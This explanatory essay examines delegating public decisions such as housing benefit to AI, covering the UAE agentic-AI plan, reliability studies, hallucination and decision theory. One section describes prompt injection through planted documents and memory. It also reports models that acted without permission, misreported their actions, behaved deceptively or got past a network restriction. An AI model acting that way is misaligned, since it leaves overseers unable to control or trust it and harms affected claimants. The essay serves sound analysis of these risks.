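# Delegating social decisions to unreliable AI: the arguments and the evidence

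## What it means to hand a social decision to AI

A social decision is one that an institution makes about people or on their behalf, such as granting a benefit, detaining a defendant or writing a rule. An institution delegates the decision to AI when it lets an AI system's output determine the outcome, either outright or unless a person intervenes. These systems range from statistical models that score a claim for risk to agents, which are programs that plan a task and carry it out with little supervision.

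Supporters and opponents of large-scale delegation agree that the systems make mistakes and that newer models still have reliability problems. They disagree about whether to compare the systems with an ideal official or with the officials who do the work now, who bears the consequences of errors, and whether anyone can catch them.

### Four degrees of delegation

Suppose a warehouse worker whose hours vary claims housing benefit. In March her employer paid her two months' wages at once, so the payroll record shows an income above the limit for that month. But the legal test is average income over three months, and by that test she qualifies. An AI system checks her claim against the payroll record and outputs "refuse". The effect of that output depends on how much of the decision the benefit office has delegated to the system.

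If the AI only advises, its recommendation goes to a caseworker, who reads the file and makes the decision. Strictly, this is not delegation, since nothing happens to the claim until he acts. He may notice the double payment and grant the benefit. But a caseworker with sixty files to clear in a day may also copy the recommendation, in which case the AI is in effect making the decision.

The office may instead let the AI's decision stand unless a person overrides it. A refusal then takes effect after, say, two working days if no officer stops it. The officer and the screen may be the same as in the advisory arrangement, but a file that nobody opens now ends in a refusal instead of a delay. Offices that adopt this arrangement to save labour are unlikely to have someone open every file. They may check only a sample, or the cases in which the system reports low confidence, and a claim that conflicts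 with an official payroll figure may not be among those cases.

A further step is to let the AI decide and leave the claimant to appeal. No official checks the refusal before it reaches her, so she, rather than the office, has to find any mistake. She has to understand the letter, find out that the limit applies to a three-month average, collect her payslips and file in time, and she has to pay her rent in the meantime.

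The AI may also write the rules by which the office decides later cases. For example, a ministry might ask a system to simplify the housing benefit rules, and the draft might replace the three-month average with a monthly limit, which is easier to check. If the ministry adopts the draft, refusing the worker's claim is correct under the new rule. A careful caseworker or an appeal tribunal would refuse it too, even if no AI system ever touched her file. If there is a mistake, it is in the rule, and someone has to ask what the benefit is for to see it. Human control over rule-writing can also vary. A minister may read the draft closely, or sign it because the system's earlier drafts were fine, but in either case one output settles thousands of later claims.

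An institution can use different arrangements for different decisions. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Manish Ranjan of the market research firm IDC recommends that governments establish in advance which decisions they can automate fully, which require human review and which people must lead. This is sensible, but "human review" could cover both a caseworker who must approve each refusal and an officer who may object to one, and that difference could decide the outcome for the warehouse worker.

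### Extensive delegation and the United Arab Emirates plan

Delegation is extensive when it covers a large share of an institution's or a society's decisions. A city that lets software issue all its parking permits has delegated that task completely, but not extensively. A government could take AI advice on every matter and still have delegated almost nothing. Judging a plan requires knowing both what share of decisions it covers and how fully it delegates them.

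The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made an unusually explicit commitment about how much of its government will move to AI. On 23 April 2026 its Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a framework to move half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, uses that wording but elsewhere adds government operations to the sectors and services. In a post that appears in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, he wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) defines agentic AI as AI that can understand requests, analyse information and carry out tasks on a person's behalf,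 choosing the necessary steps and tools. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) uses a similar definition in an addendum to its technical standard. The addendum is meant to help agencies maintain human oversight and control as systems become more autonomous.

Later official texts describe the target more loosely. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November 2026 aims at "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of government operations, services and procedures, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A tax inspector who works with an AI assistant would plausibly satisfy that wording, but it is much less clear that he would satisfy "autonomous execution and decision-making". Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% is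 achievable if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, particularly simple, high-volume ones. He said that problems of trust, governance and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

The UAE government has moved quickly to prepare for agentic AI in federal services. On 18 May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its own minister or head and to set its own targets and indicators, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. It also approved a first list of services to convert and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. In June, workshop organisers asked federal entities to pick a service or process to redesign and launch within 90 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic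 AI in Government*. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reported that two central bodies, the Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, went further and adopted targets of 75%. An official laboratory for testing such services opened on 22 October. In November the Cabinet approved FedAI, a common platform for federal bodies to develop and run their agents, and The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported that its first outside partners had joined. Mira, an assistant that the public will use to deal with federal services, is due in March 2027.

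Incentives push in the same direction. Under the April announcement, ministers and directors general will be judged partly on how fast they adopt the new model. The Prime Minister also named quality of implementation as a criterion, but officials with a two-year deadline have an obvious reason to convert the easy services first and to be generous about what they count as converted.

So far the agents do less than the April wording suggests. The federal government launched its first four on 20 May, and The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes their work. One helps procurement teams with sourcing, one improves the verification and review of data in tax audits, one gives customer service staff quick access to information, and one manages IT services and helps technical staff solve problems. By that description, at least three of the four support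 employees who still make the decisions.

Some systems in the UAE already complete transactions by themselves, mostly in single emirates, whose governments are separate from the federal one. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) lists them as of 30 October. TAMM, Abu Dhabi's services platform, automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. Ajman announced in July that it had completed the country's first renewal of a trade licence by agentic AI. Dubai's electricity and water authority reported that it had turned 16 of its 21 services, or 76%, into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services" in less than 90 days. However, a single framework for reconciling payments supports 13 of those 16, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many judgements about people the authority has handed over. TAMM's figure of 95% of requests processed "using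 AI" has the same weakness, because it covers both assistants that sort requests and systems that grant them.

There is no comparable number for the federal target. WAM's *UAE builds future through innovation, infrastructure development* (1 December 2026) gives the latest count, around 140 AI assistants on a government platform. Neither this report nor WAM's account of the November strategy gives an error rate or the share of services or decisions already converted. All the figures come from the government or its news agency. Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء* reports that a few days before the WAM count, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai, described the aim as moving from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work. His description suggests that much of the federal programme was still at the testing stage.

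The November strategy does aim to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, but WAM gives no baseline. The goal is hard to interpret literally, since a process that is already right more than 53% of the time cannot become 90% more accurate. Perhaps the Cabinet means 90% fewer errors, which would be a demanding aim that people could check if the starting figure were published.

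Officials have also promised limits. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) describes a model that keeps people in control of consequential decisions, and in a guide issued in August, the project's national committee tells designers to get a customer's consent before an agent acts. How much the promise limits AI in practice depends on which decisions officials class as consequential. Asianet Newsable's *UAE launches agentic AI project to transform 50% of govt operations* reported that officials outlined frameworks for classifying tasks at another August workshop, under the motto "human leads, AI enables". The same workshop extended the project to policymaking, and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs wants to cut the time that policies and legislation take. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* mentions an AI system for regulation that is supposed to speed up law-making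 by as much as 70%. These plans don't let AI make the law, but they do put it to work on the texts that settle later cases, where a mistake would have the widest effect.

### Error rates, and why most alarms can be false

An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong by a stated standard. The standard needs stating because the same decision can be an error under one standard but not another. Refusing the warehouse worker's claim, for example, is wrong under the three-month rule but correct under the monthly one. If an office measures its AI against what its caseworkers usually decide, it will count the caseworkers' habitual mistakes as correct decisions.

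A single error rate also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. A false positive occurs when the system reports something that is not there, as when a fraud detector flags an honest claim. A false negative occurs when the system misses something that is there, as when the detector passes a fraudulent claim. In a benefits office, a false positive may leave a family without rent money, while a false negative costs public money, and few people would weigh the two equally. The labels depend on what the system is looking for. If it looks for eligible claimants instead of fraudulent ones, wrongly refusing a claim is a false negative.

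How often a flag is right depends on the detector's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that contain what the detector is looking for. Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and runs a detector that correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
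| Flag | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| No flag | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 950 of the 1,000 frauds. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, which is 4,950 people. Of its 5,900 flags, then, 4,950 are wrong, or 84%. In the notation of probability, the chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

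The detector is working as intended. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest claims produces more flags than a high success rate on fraudulent ones. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, 32% of the same detector's flags would be wrong. If fraud stayed at 1% and the detector correctly cleared 99% of honest claims, about half of its flags would still be wrong.

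The overall error rate is a poor guide to the detector's usefulness. The detector makes 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 claims, a rate of 5%. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would make only 1,000 mistakes, a rate of 1%. Whether 950 detected frauds are worth 4,950 false alarms depends on how much good each detection does and how much harm each false alarm does, and both depend on what the office does with a flag.

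If the detector's flags are only advisory, all 5,900 go to caseworkers. About five in six concern honest people, for whom a false alarm means a delay and some staff time, provided the caseworkers really check. If a flag stops payment instead, 4,950 honest households lose their money before they can appeal. Suppose one in five of them appeals and every appeal succeeds. The office then restores 990 claims, and 3,960 honest claimants go without a benefit they are entitled to. Its records show 990 reversals in 100,000 decisions, which looks like an error rate of about 1% when the true rate is 5%. The records also omit the 50 frauds the detector missed, since nobody appeals against a payment.

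## Which reliability flaws persist, and how they are measured

Suppose two AI systems each decide 90% of housing benefit claims correctly. The rigid one gets ordinary claims right every time but wrongly refuses the tenth of claimants whose employers paid them two months' wages at once. The erratic one has about a one in ten chance of getting any claim wrong, so it could grant a claim in the morning and refuse the same claim in the afternoon. An office could make the rigid system safe by sending every file with a double payment to a caseworker. No such rule would help with the erratic system, because nothing in a file shows whether the system will fail on it.

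Both systems have the same average accuracy, so the office can't use it to tell which one it has. Reliability covers how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how severe its failures are, none of which average accuracy measures.

### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), adapts an approach from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long assessed different aspects of reliability separately. It divides the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether its performance holds up under changes that should not matter, such as the wording of a request or the format of a date. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when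 it is likely to fail. Safety, which the study defines narrowly, is how rarely an agent breaks its operating rules and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to simulated customers and changes records in a database, for example to issue a refund or cancel a booking. These tasks are closer to administrative work than GAIA's are. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

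Each agent attempted every task five times. The group also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the agent received. After each attempt, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model then checked the record of the attempt for broken rules.

The formula for outcome consistency is

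C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks, p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, and the sum runs over all tasks. A task with a success rate of 0.9 scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. A rate of 0.8 scores 0.36, and a rate of 0.5 scores 0, because the outcome is then as uncertain as a coin toss. A task on which the agent always fails scores 1, just like one on which it always succeeds. The rigid benefit system would therefore have a consistency of 1 and the erratic one a consistency of 0.64, though both are right 90% of the time.

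In five runs, a single failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36. Such a small sample can also make an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If the agent's true success rate on a task is one half, the task should score 0, but some sets of five runs will be more uniform by chance, which raises the average score to 0.2.

### What improved and what hardly did

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

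Rule-breaking fell markedly in the newest models. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, also improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. But every agent was still severely overconfident on τ-bench, where only the newer Claude models had improved, and only modestly.

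Consistency hardly improved. Agents that could complete a task often failed at it on another run, and they tended to choose the same kinds of action but perform them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a problem. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for example, an agent that operated a computer with GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. If a vendor shows a client the best of several attempts, the client sees the 78% rate, but a claimant's file normally goes through once, and the agent needs to succeed on that run.

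Agents also remained poor at telling their successes from their failures, an ability researchers call discrimination. This is different from calibration. A system that reports 70% confidence in every decision and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an office can't use its scores to pick out doubtful claims for a caseworker. On GAIA, discrimination did not noticeably improve, and in some of the newest models it got worse. On τ-bench it generally rose, yet for most models, setting aside the low-confidence cases still removed no more errors than setting aside cases at random. With scores like these, an office whose staff checked only the low-confidence claims would be checking little more than a random sample.

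Rewording a request could lower the models' accuracy, and on GAIA the drop was sharp for several of them. This is rather surprising, because most models coped well with failed tools and altered data formats, which sound like harder problems. People claiming benefits don't describe their circumstances in standard phrases, so sensitivity to wording could make the outcome of a claim depend on how the claimant writes.

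### Would a better model make these measurements unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of the work agents do. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and used a language model to judge safety. Where they could, they minimized random variation in the models' output, which may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The study used only 26 customer service tasks. Its newest models are from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra.

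The choice of scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, gave agents the code and data of published scientific papers and asked them to reproduce the results. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. An institution that wants to know how reliable its AI is therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use, since the model's published scores could be far too high or far too low.

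Perfect accuracy would remove these flaws, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. Some people would therefore say that developers might as well concentrate on capability. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this reasoning holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Below that level, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the rigid and erratic systems do.

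The consistency formula shows how far the objection holds. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy this minimum is 0.96, so a very accurate agent must also be highly consistent. At 70% it is only 0.16, so the agent could be either consistent or erratic. This fits the results of Nadgir and colleagues, who ran five highly accurate agents repeatedly and found that the most accurate was also the most consistent, although the sample was small.

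Better accuracy did not help these agents recognise their mistakes, though. They succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing. Oddly, their confidence was far too low, while that of the agents on τ-bench was far too high. In both cases, an official who relied on the stated confidence would have learned little about which results to check.

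### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that handles a claim from start to finish has to read the application, find the payroll record, identify the rule that applies, calculate the average income and write the letter. If every step must succeed and failures are independent, the probability that the whole task succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step. A ten-step task therefore succeeds about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and about 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must be about 99.9% reliable.

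In practice, failures often aren't independent. If the agent misreads the payroll record, the calculation and the letter will both be wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gave the wrong probability that all of them would succeed.

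For a chain of steps, failing together is actually better than failing separately. If the same 5% of claims defeat every one of the ten steps, the other 95% go through correctly, instead of 60%. But shared failures make it much harder to catch errors by adding a second AI as a checker. Suppose the first agent gets 5% of claims wrong and the checker misses 5% of errors. If the two fail independently, only 0.25% of claims end in an undetected error. If they share the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 5%, and the checker has added nothing except cost. (A fault that many separate decisions share is a larger danger still.)

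An agent may also notice and repair a mistake, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate its reliability. How much such repairs help is uncertain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that leading systems still have difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

Sometimes each component does roughly what its designers intended and the result is still wrong. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. They also report that in some hierarchies, where one agent hands work down to others, authorisation breaches were more common with more levels, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. A government that measured only completed tasks would see an improvement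 and miss the breaches.

### Fabricated answers

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In a benefits office, a model might cite a regulation that does not exist or a payslip that nobody submitted. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training produces such errors and that the usual way of grading models causes them to persist.

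Their argument about training starts from an easier problem, deciding whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when it generates statements is then at least

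2 × (its error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays the correction |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the researchers argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. A model that does badly on the test must therefore also generate many false statements.

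A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it cannot work out a stranger's date of birth, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training, even if everything in the data is true. Many facts in an administrative file are like this, such as what one employer paid one worker in March.

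Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, most of the main benchmarks hinder this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing always has the higher expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points instead, guessing would raise the expected score only when p − 3(1 − p) is positive, where p is the model's confidence, so p would have to be above 75%. The researchers want to change the scoring of the leading benchmarks along these lines instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, repeats the case and reports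 that even state-of-the-art models still have the problem.

Critics disagree about whether better incentives would be enough to stop fabrication. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that fabrication comes from the models' architecture, which makes them fill gaps wherever their data is sparse, and that only an added component can stop it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, in which some hallucination is guaranteed and grading makes it worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will fail on the inputs an office actually has, and it is consistent with any rate from one in a billion claims to one in three.

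OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that perfect accuracy is impossible, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never fabricate anything. If a benefits office's system passed 15% of claims to a caseworker because it lacked the information to decide them, those claims would take longer, but the system would not have refused them on invented grounds.

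It is less clear that today's models abstain when they should. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one missing a key detail. For example, the incomplete version of a question about Geronimo's tribe was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer these, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete versions. Across both versions, the models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers.

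These error rates would probably be lower in a real office. The models answered from memory, with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, whereas a benefits system would normally have access to the file. An office should worry more that the models filled in missing information without mentioning it, because incomplete applications are common. The result also fits the theory that grading encourages guessing, though it doesn't confirm it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the analysis by Kalai's group names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but does not separate their effects by experiment.

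### Hidden instructions and actions beyond the agent's authority

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it has no completely reliable way to tell them apart. Someone who supplies a document can therefore include wording that the model may treat as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. This is a problem for public administration because most of the documents come from people with a stake in the decision.

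Pan and colleagues cite two 2025 studies which showed that attackers can influence an agent's later actions by planting material in the documents it searches or in its stored memory. Neither study shows how often such attacks would succeed against a well-defended system, and the Princeton robustness scores don't show this either, because that study left out deliberate attacks. The weakness is likely to last because it arises from how the models take in text. A better model may resist more attacks without becoming immune, so Pan and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent has permission to do and placing checks outside it that it cannot waive.

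An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately reported its actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it behaved more deceptively than the earlier model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date.

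The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. For example, if a payroll record is missing, a persistent agent might look for it in another department's database. This could be diligence or a breach of privacy, depending on permissions the task may not mention.

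Problems also appeared in OpenAI models other than GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training on a different model, and had designed to work offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

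These findings seem to conflict with the Princeton result that newer models break fewer rules, but the tasks were very different. A customer service agent with a short list of tools has few opportunities to exceed its authority, while the Astra models were meant for long, complex work with little human involvement. A government that gives its AI agents more freedom should probably not expect them to do as well as the customer service agents did. OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problems before release, but the press accounts give no rates, so outsiders cannot judge from them how often the model misbehaved.

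### What fast progress changes

The best reason to doubt that these flaws will last is how fast AI is improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, meaning that the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

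A system's 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times in five. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because systems fail more often on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is more relevant to delegation, but it is still a low standard, since a benefits office could hardly accept wrong results on one claim in five. The tasks a system handles reliably can therefore be much shorter than its headline 50% horizon. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before.

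Still, as horizons grow, reliability on any fixed task should improve. If a system completes a two-hour task half the time this year and its horizons keep growing, the same task will eventually fall within its 80% horizon, and later within a stricter one. Researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones, which may make AI look more permanently unreliable than it would be at a stable administrative job, such as processing benefit claims, where the tasks don't get longer each year. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that progress is uneven and that leading systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, so an office can't assume that AI has improved at the work it does.

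The evidence that flaws persist is strongest for inconsistency and poor self-assessment, which the Princeton group measured across two years of releases. Fabrication and unauthorised action have also continued into models from 2026. The grounds for predicting that future models will keep these faults vary. The theory of fabrication applies less when an office supplies the relevant records and lets the system abstain. The reason to expect more scope violations is that OpenAI has not yet solved the trade-off between persisting at a task and showing restraint, but nobody has shown that it is insoluble. Models will plausibly remain vulnerable to hidden instructions because of how they read text, but the demonstrations so far do not show how large the risk will be once an office has restricted its agents' permissions.

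## When delegating to a fallible system is rational

AI systems and caseworkers both make mistakes, so whether a benefits office should use an AI system depends partly on how the two compare. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the sum of each possible error's probability times its harm, plus the cost of making the decision. By this measure, delegating is rational if the expected loss is lower with the AI than with the people who would otherwise decide.

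### The basic comparison

Suppose caseworkers get 10% of housing benefit claims wrong, an error costs £1,000 on average, and the caseworker's time costs £50 per claim. The expected loss per claim is

0.10 × 1,000 + 50 = £150.

An AI system gets 12% of claims wrong but costs only £5 per claim to run, so its expected loss is

0.12 × 1,000 + 5 = £125.

The office does better with the less accurate system, because the £45 it saves on each decision outweighs the £20 that the extra errors cost. (In some kinds of decision the AI may also err less than people do, which would make the choice easier.)

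The answer depends heavily on the cost of an error. If the AI's errors cost £1,500 each, its expected loss rises to £185 and the office should keep its caseworkers. The two options break even when an AI error costs about £1,208, the solution to 0.12c + 5 = 150. If errors cost £1,000 whoever makes them, the AI becomes the worse choice once it gets more than 14.5% of claims wrong.

The AI's errors could cost more on average than the caseworkers' if more of them are wrongful refusals. Say that a wrongful refusal costs £1,600, since the tenant may fall behind on her rent, and a wrongful grant costs £400, since the office can recover some of the money. If caseworkers make both mistakes equally often, their average error costs £1,000. If the AI makes 12 errors in every hundred claims and 11 are refusals, its average error costs £1,500. An office that compared only the error rates, 10% for caseworkers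 and 12% for the AI, would miss this difference. It could also include other costs, such as the cost of delay, which would favour the AI if it decides faster.

### Accuracy, values and reach

An AI system can decide a claim badly because it is mistaken about the facts, or because it pursues something the office doesn't want, for example if its developers trained it to keep payments down. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses how a "principal", the person or body with a decision to make, should weigh these two problems before delegating it to an agent. The paper considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the range of problems and actions available to it.

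People often delegate to agents who don't fully share their values. Investors, for example, use financial advisers who charge fees the investors would rather not pay. If the principal and the agent would face the same decisions, the rule above applies, and delegating is rational if the expected loss from the agent's decisions is no higher than from the principal's own. An agent with somewhat different values can pass this test if it is sufficiently better informed than the principal.

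Delegation can also fail. In one of the paper's examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she always opens. Bob has a clue that rules out one of the values, but when he judges whether the box is worth opening, he either adds 4 to its payoff or subtracts 3, with equal probability. He therefore opens some boxes he should leave closed and passes up others that are worth opening. The outcomes that Herrmann and colleagues list average about 1.92 for Alice if Bob decides, slightly less than the 2 she gets without him.

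Delegating can be rational when the delegate has access to more options, even if both parties have the same beliefs and values. In another example, Alice can open three boxes, while Bob can open the same three and two more that always pay. If both choose sensibly, Alice gets about 0.67 per box on average and Bob gets 1.9, so she gains by delegating to him even if he charges a modest fee. A benefits system might search every payroll record for people who qualify but have never applied, which no team of caseworkers has time to do. The same access could make a badly designed system more harmful, since it could recover supposed debts from people no official would have looked at.

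### Trusting a system with every decision

The conditions become much stricter if the principal wants to delegate any decision that might come up, which Herrmann and colleagues call universal delegation. Take first the case where the agent shares her values and differs only in its beliefs. According to a theorem that they draw from earlier work by Kevin Dorst and others (2021), universal delegation is rational exactly when the principal totally trusts the agent:

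E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

Here E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. If the principal learns only that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must then expect X to be at least t herself. For example, an official who learns that the AI puts a claimant's chance of being eligible at 80% or more must also put it at 80% or more. The same must hold for the claimant's income, arrears and anything else a decision could depend on.

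The paper illustrates this with two possible states of the world, which we can think of as a claimant being eligible or ineligible. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. The official considers the two states equally likely, so she expects 0 from either decision if she makes it herself. The AI gives eligibility a probability of 0.8 if the claimant is eligible, and ineligibility a probability of 0.9 if the claimant is ineligible. By the AI's probabilities, granting the claim has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first state, and refusing it has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the second, so the AI grants it in the first and refuses it in the second. Both decisions are right, so the official expects 1 from delegating. The AI is never certain, but its probabilities are closer to the truth than hers in each state, which is enough for total trust.

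An overconfident system fails the condition. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence in a batch of fraud flags, but only 70% of them are correct. If stopping a fraudulent payment gains 1 and stopping an honest one loses 1, acting on the flags is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per case. If stopping an honest payment instead loses 9, because the household may lose its home, acting on the flags is worth 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. The AI would still stop the payments, because at 95% confidence it would estimate the value of each stop as 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. The office could rationally use this system for the first kind of decision but not for the second. The Princeton group found severe overconfidence in customer service agents, which is a good reason not to delegate everything to them.

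If values can differ too, universal delegation requires almost complete agreement. Herrmann and colleagues prove that once the principal learns what the agent believes and wants, the agent must share every strict preference she then has between two actions. The reason is that a single disagreement is enough to do damage. Suppose an AI agrees with the ministry about everything except self-employed claimants with incomplete accounts, whom it would rather refuse than ask for more papers. There is then a possible decision whose two options have the same results in every other situation and differ only in this one. The AI would choose the option that the ministry likes less, so the ministry would do better to make that decision itself. (The proof assumes that actions can be combined freely enough to create such a decision.)

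A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can tolerate much more disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues describe someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, and will buy the bet if the price is below that probability. She believes the agent is far too cautious, and that rain is certain when the agent's estimate is 60% and impossible when it is 40%.

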